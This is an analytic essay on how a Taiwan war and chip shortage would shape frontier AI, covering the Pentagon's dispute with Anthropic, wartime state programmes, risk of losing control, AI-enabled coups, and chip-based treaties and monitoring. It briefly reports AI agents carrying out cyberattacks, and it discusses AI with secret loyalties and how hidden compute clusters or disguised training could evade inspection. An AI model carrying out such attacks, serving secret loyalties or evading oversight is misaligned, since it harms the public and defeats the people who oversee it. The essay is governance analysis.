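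The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came closer to coercion. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to allow unrestricted military use, and officials threatened to use the DPA if it refused. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said the government had never used the DPA to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service, according to WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

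Anthropic refused, and the government punished the company instead of commandeering its models. On 27 February, the day before the United States attacked Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department also put two Claude models under export controls for 18 days, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

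The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August, a California court struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic was still challenging that decision in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

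The second ruling could matter a lot for alignment because, on the court's reasoning, the government could treat a model's trained refusal to do something dangerous as a defect. The court accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to a model after delivery, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. It also held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent.

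The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers. By May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. In September its technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In a war, the government would have a stronger reason to carry out its original threat if one company's model were clearly the best and nobody had spare chips.

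On 4 October, Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, a small coordinating group with no laboratory or chips of its own. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of two civilian agencies. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will also recommend ways to respond to AI incidents under existing legal powers. In a crisis, it could end up deciding who gets compute.

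### How fast wartime programmes worked

The American synthetic rubber programme is the best precedent for replacing a lost Asian supply. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber supply. The country had been using roughly 600,000 tons a year and made very little synthetic rubber.

| Year | American synthetic rubber output, tons | Share of pre-war rubber use |
|---|---|---|
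| 1941 | 8,000 | 1% |
| 1942 | 22,000 | 4% |
| 1943 | 230,000 | 38% |
| 1944 | 750,000 | 125% |
| 1945 | 820,000 | 137% |

The government paid for the plants, and rubber, oil and chemical companies ran them and pooled their patents, but the plants produced almost nothing in the first year. The country got through that year with a stockpile and strict rationing, including limits on petrol that were partly meant to save tyres.

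Chips would be much harder to replace than rubber was. German companies had been making a similar rubber on a large scale since the 1930s, and an American oil company had access to their patents. The United States also had the raw materials and plenty of engineers who could build chemical plants. Fabs, by contrast, depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's engineers. One standard type of rubber was also good enough for most tyres throughout the war, while AI companies want much better chips every two years. So the earlier estimate of five to ten years for chips is more believable than the three years rubber took.

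AI does have one advantage. Tyres wear out quickly, but a government could start its programme with existing chips taken from other users.

The Manhattan Project did something similar with other materials. It went from an army programme in mid-1942 to a tested bomb in July 1945, partly because it had the highest priority rating for scarce supplies. When copper was too scarce for the magnets that separated uranium, the Treasury lent the project about 14,700 tons of silver instead. The project also tried several ways of making bomb fuel at the same time, which few private companies would have paid for.

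The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised most other American war research, is probably a better model for AI. It signed contracts with universities and companies instead of building its own laboratories, and its work included radar, the proximity fuse and the mass production of penicillin. The radar laboratory at MIT grew to nearly 4,000 people. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that places that received more OSRD money became centres of invention, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. The money also permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies that OSRD funded.

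The evidence from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) suggests that a wartime AI programme could affect the direction of research long after the war. It is weaker evidence that state money would speed AI up, because OSRD turned scientists who had never had much government funding towards urgent problems, whereas frontier AI companies already have thousands of specialists, enormous budgets and strong reasons to hurry.

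### Why a state programme could be more dangerous

The Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" expressed the view that defeat would be worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI.

A simple calculation shows how. Let p be the added risk of losing control if a state presses ahead, q the amount by which pressing ahead lowers its risk of defeat, and d how bad defeat seems compared with losing control. Leaders who reason this way will press ahead if:

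p < q × d

If leaders think defeat is a fifth as bad as losing control of AI, and that pressing ahead lowers the risk of defeat by 50 percentage points, they will accept up to a 10% risk of losing control. In peacetime, pressing ahead might barely lower the risk of defeat. In a war it lowers that risk more, so leaders will accept a higher risk of losing control even if AI has become no safer.

Secrecy would make the risk harder to estimate. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 increased the pressure on Congress to act. If agents in a classified project did the same thing, most lawmakers and outside researchers would never hear about it, nor would other developers who might be about to repeat the mistake. Project leaders with a military deadline could also overrule their safety staff, who couldn't go to the press or easily take another job in the field.

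A programme can also outlast its original purpose. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't have one, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. An AI programme that began as a response to a blockade might likewise continue at full speed after the blockade ended.

A rival could also sabotage a state AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how attacks could escalate from spying to secretly degrading training runs, then to openly attacking data centres, first by hacking and then with missiles, and finally to a wider war. They expect the threat of such attacks to deter any country from trying to dominate the world through AI, roughly as nuclear weapons deter a first strike. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction.

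This could delay frontier AI a lot, as *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also suggests. But the deterrent would be weaker in a war over Taiwan, because China couldn't threaten to start a war over an American AI project if the war had already begun. Hiding the project wouldn't be easy. Satellites would spot a large site in the desert, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as a normal one.

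Secret sabotage could also make safety tests harder to interpret. If a model started to behave strangely, researchers might not know whether its training had gone wrong or a Chinese agent had tampered with the data. If they blamed every strange result on spies, they could miss signs of real misalignment.

The last major concern is who would control the AI. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and police, who sometimes refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. It identifies three main risks: AI systems that are loyal to a head of state rather than to the law, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

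A secret wartime programme would make all three more likely. The president would already have emergency powers, the military would be using AI widely, and few people would know what the best models could do. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance had limited effect in 2026 because the Pentagon could use other suppliers, but it caused a public argument and two court cases. A merged project might leave no company that could refuse.

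### Why it could be safer

The best argument for a state programme is that fewer developers would be racing each other. If five American companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be about 23%. A single project could have a 10% chance, twice that of any one company, and still be much safer than all five together.

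However, this assumes the companies' risks are independent. If all five companies used similar methods, they might all succeed or all fail for the same reason, and the total risk would be close to 5%. A careless single project would then be worse. Merging American companies also wouldn't remove a Chinese state programme. Two state projects with independent 10% risks would have a 19% chance of at least one failure, which cancels most of the benefit of merging.

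Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would start one by 2027 or 2028, probably by working with the leading companies much as the Pentagon works with weapons makers. He thinks start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a stolen model would destroy the American lead. If the lead were safe, he argues, the project could use some of that time to work on alignment during the most dangerous period.

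Security would probably improve, because a government can vet staff, isolate networks and use its own spies to look for intruders. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large fraction of the top researchers on such a project would have to be Chinese nationals. In a war with China, strict vetting would remove many of them, and relaxing it to keep them would undo much of its benefit.

A government could also stop a dangerous project without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake it. And secret wartime work can be cautious. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and they went ahead only after calculations put the risk below that. But nobody can do a similar calculation for an advanced AI system, so a project leader who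 wanted to continue would have more room to argue for it.

The authority to stop is also useful only if leaders are willing to use it. Clayton has already rejected a pause, arguing that other countries are still developing AI, and he would be under more pressure in a war.

A president could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to improve AI safety. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump repealed the order in 2025. In wartime, the same power could give government testers access to every frontier model.

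Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western projects would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. It finds the effects on security and racing less clear, because a single project would be a larger target and might frighten China into racing harder.

This seems right, especially for a project that begins during a war. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes a government that would use its lead for safety, but a wartime government would have strong reasons to use it to win. An arrangement like OSRD's would be less dangerous than a merger. If two or three companies held contracts, and independent testers and members of Congress had security clearances, some people outside the project could still object.

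### Could state money make up for the lost chips?

Money would help very little at first. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American output, which would be about $130 billion a year today. The five hyperscalers were already on course to invest about six times that in 2026. A wartime government could spend far more, but it would face the same chip shortage.

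The 2026 fuel shortage was a smaller example of this problem. In October the Trump administration used the DPA to put $150 million into petrol and diesel production. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, said there was "no slack in U.S. refining", so production couldn't rise whatever politicians wanted (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Fabs have no slack either, so political demand couldn't raise chip production.

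State funding could do more later by paying for replacement fabs, but a serious fab programme would need a new law because the DPA's budget is too small. Congress has given the DPA at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 financial year, mostly for the pandemic, while TSMC alone planned to invest more than $50 billion in 2026. The Pentagon has asked for another $30.4 billion for 2027, but largely for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

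Taking chips from other users would help the favoured developer much sooner. Suppose a war began at the end of 2026, no new chips arrived for two years, and the government moved a fifth of American compute to the leading developer. If that developer had started with 2.5 times as much as OpenAI used a year earlier, the result would be roughly this:

| | Millions of H100-equivalents before | After the transfer | Share of old trend after two years |
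|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured developer | 4.4 | 11.6 | 42% |
| All other American users | 31.6 | 24.4 | 12% |

Without the transfer, frontier work and civilian AI would both be at 16% of trend. With it, frontier work would be set back much less than civilian AI, which would lose nearly a quarter of its existing chips as well as all its growth. Hospitals, software companies and ordinary chatbot users would have to pay more for AI or use smaller models.

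The favoured developer would still fall behind where it would have been without the invasion. At the growth rates used earlier, the transfer would add only about four months of normal progress. Giving the developer every new chip the United States could still get, perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents over two years, might add another month. Together, these measures might reduce the delay to frontier AI from about two and a half years to about two.

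Even this assumes that the programme runs smoothly. If merging companies and vetting staff halved the pace of algorithmic progress during those two years, the project would lose about two and a half months, or nearly half of its gain. It also assumes that the government uses the chips to build better models. If the military used most of the chips to run existing models for the war, frontier development could slow more under a state programme than it would under private companies.

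## Would disruption make deliberate control of AI easier or harder?

A war over Taiwan would probably make deliberate control of AI harder. Scarce chips are easier to count and ration, but the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, would be fighting each other, and each would be building chip plants that the other couldn't inspect. A short crisis that frightened both governments might make control easier.

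### Why chips are a useful lever

Governments could try to limit AI by restricting chips, data, algorithms or researchers. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are the easiest of these to govern. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and officials can count chips and measure their speed. Ideas are much harder to contain. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

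Control of AI is also easier because so few companies can make AI chips. Chips may be easier to track than uranium, to which analysts often compare them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each item on the main international control list for nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

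The most detailed plan for using this lever is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China lead a coalition whose members would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and inspect those above 10²²
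- move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored site within 120 days
- track new chips from the logic and memory fabs to the data centre, and halt production wherever inspectors couldn't do this
- restrict research into more capable general AI

The limit of 16 chips comes from a simple calculation:

days of training = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of top speed × 86,400)

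Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s running at half their top speed could exceed the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to exceed the upper limit of 10²⁴.

Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard for the island to sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way Taiwan handles nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an arrangement that includes the United States. China has tolerated this for decades, so it might accept something similar for TSMC.

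### What scarcity would make easier

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the second job would become much smaller.

The third job is the hardest, and how hard it is depends on the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. A site with 1,000 has cooling like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner were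 trying to hide it.

A chip shortage would make control a little easier. Hidden chips wear out, and their owners would struggle to replace them. Wartime rationing would also require officials to find out who had chips and what they were doing with them, which is information needed to enforce a treaty. But those records would be secret, and high prices would give smugglers more reason to keep chips out of them.

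A halt in production would also delay better monitoring. Engineers could build location trackers and usage meters into new chips, but they would have to modify chips already in use. If every new chip had such a device and the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, chips with the devices would provide 84% of that compute after two years. If a war held chip output to a tenth of its prewar level over the same period, the share would be about 11%. Inspectors would need to find the older chips in either case, but monitoring would depend much more on finding them after a war.

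Some monitoring works from outside the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that fast power meters can reveal training in a data centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models. Most ways of disguising the training failed, and the rest made it slower or less efficient. The method requires someone to install the meter, so it can't be used at sites that inspectors haven't found or can't enter.

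### How war would weaken the lever

*The Closing Window* argues that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible and could increase the pressure to build more advanced AI. Governments might also put chips at military sites that they would never let a rival inspect.

More of the world's new chips would come from plants outside any shared tracking system. In the earlier example of destroyed fabs, the United States gains about 4 million H100-equivalents in two years, and China gains about 3 million from its own production. Chinese fabs would then make over 40% of the two countries' new compute, whereas Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

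*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments have limited time to develop controls that rely on concentrated chip manufacturing. A war would probably shorten that time, because the United States and China would both have seen the danger of depending on one island, and neither would want to depend on the other.

The change would be hard to reverse because a fab can keep making new chips long after today's chips are outdated. The draft treaty is therefore stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but any sale of tools would need the consent of both the United States and China.

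Disruption would also spread knowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chipmaking. It suggests keeping track of them, because a country would struggle to build state-of-the-art fabs without them. If TSMC's engineers fled to several countries, those countries would find it easier to build independent supply chains.

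Inspectors would lose another source of information. Data centres need many specialised parts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find undeclared sites. This works better when the suppliers are in other countries. If China bought everything from Chinese companies, American inspectors would learn very little from such records unless Beijing shared them.

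Even if none of this happened, better algorithms would weaken chip-based control during a long shortage. Suppose that when a war begins, training a dangerous system takes a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, about 400 would be enough after five years. If progress falls to half its usual pace on a logarithmic scale, about 6,400 would be enough, and a cluster of that size is too small for satellites to spot reliably. *The Closing Window* classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments that refuse inspections can still change their minds.

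### New fabs in America, Japan and Europe

TSMC's expansion abroad has so far done little to weaken the ability to control AI through the chip supply chain. Its plants in Japan and Germany are not yet useful for making AI chips, and its Arizona fab still depends on ASML's machines and Taiwanese packaging.

Akimitsu's concentration index gives a rough idea of how much the concentration of chip production could change. Suppose TSMC made all AI chips, with 80% of production in Taiwan and 20% in the United States, the split that Taiwan's economics ministry projects for advanced capacity in 2036. The index would fall from 10,000 to 6,800 when measured by country but stay at 10,000 when measured by company. If Samsung and Intel then each took 15% of the market, the company index would fall to 5,350, still about three times the level above which American authorities call a market highly concentrated.

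More plants would mean more inspections, but the IAEA already monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect the supply chain to disperse much in the coming years, and they think a secret fab for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

Spreading chip production among allies could even help preserve chip tracking as a way to control AI, since a war over Taiwan would no longer destroy most of the production an agreement was meant to track. But as more of the chip supply moved onto American soil, Washington could control it more easily, and Beijing would have more reason to suspect that an agreement to track chips was really a way to keep China short of them.

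### An accidental delay and a chosen one

A war and a treaty could both slow frontier AI by two or three years, but they would do it in very different ways.

| | Loss of Taiwan's chips in a war | Negotiated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Leaders fighting over Taiwan, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI | The American and Chinese governments |
| When it starts | When the war does | When both governments are worried enough |
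| What it limits | New chips | Large training runs and some research |
| How rivals check | Mostly by spying | Inspections, chip registers and power meters |
| How it ends | As fabs recover, whether or not AI is safer | In stages, if the agreement holds |
| Main costs | Deaths, a depression and a risk of nuclear war | Lost benefits from better AI, intrusive inspections, losses for investors |

How the slowdown ends may be the most important difference for alignment. Scher and colleagues would lift the limits only after alignment researchers had solved problems for years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked. After a war, companies would use new chips as soon as they could buy them.

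A treaty could also leave a large compute overhang if it collapsed after chips had piled up for years. Partly for this reason, the draft lets the two governments cap annual chip production. It also restricts research, so better algorithms would be less likely to undo the limits on chips.

The plan has serious drawbacks even if it works. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They also say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

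The proposals AI companies made in 2026 are much milder. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei suggested, for example, wouldn't require anyone to find every chip in the world. That would make it easier to accept, but it would provide far less time, and companies would still need a way to check that their rivals were waiting too.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they are far from limiting development. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest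 in more talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the work had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He described a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and expected the two countries to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. He didn't mention limiting training or counting chips.

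Even the warning channel would take more work to set up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. He thought the channel could still be useful when tensions were high if it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

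These talks could lead to something larger, because the draft treaty is also meant to start with exchanges of information and expand in stages. American and Soviet leaders accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. They set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan that ended after a few frightening weeks might have a similar effect. But the missile crisis ended without a war, and if export controls were enough to derail the talks in Switzerland, a blockade would almost certainly do more damage.

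### What a war would cost

A war over Taiwan would kill a huge number of people. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands without any direct fighting between nuclear powers. About 23 million people live in Taiwan, and even a blockade could cut off most of their electricity, endangering anyone who depends on medical equipment, refrigerated medicine or pumped water.

The economic collapse would kill people too. Bloomberg Economics estimates a 9.6% loss of world output, about three times the fall in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. The poorest countries would be least able to cope, despite having no part in the war.

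The worst danger is nuclear escalation. Some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an American attack on them could look like an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces. A losing government might also threaten to use nuclear weapons to force a settlement, then feel unable to back down. Nobody knows how likely this is, but even a 1% chance of a nuclear exchange that killed 100 million people would add a million deaths to the war's expected death toll.

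A war over Taiwan would be a terrible way to delay AI, even for someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The deaths would be just as bad whether or not the war slowed AI. Any delay might last only two or three years, alignment research could end up further behind, and the war could destroy the trust needed for a much longer slowdown.
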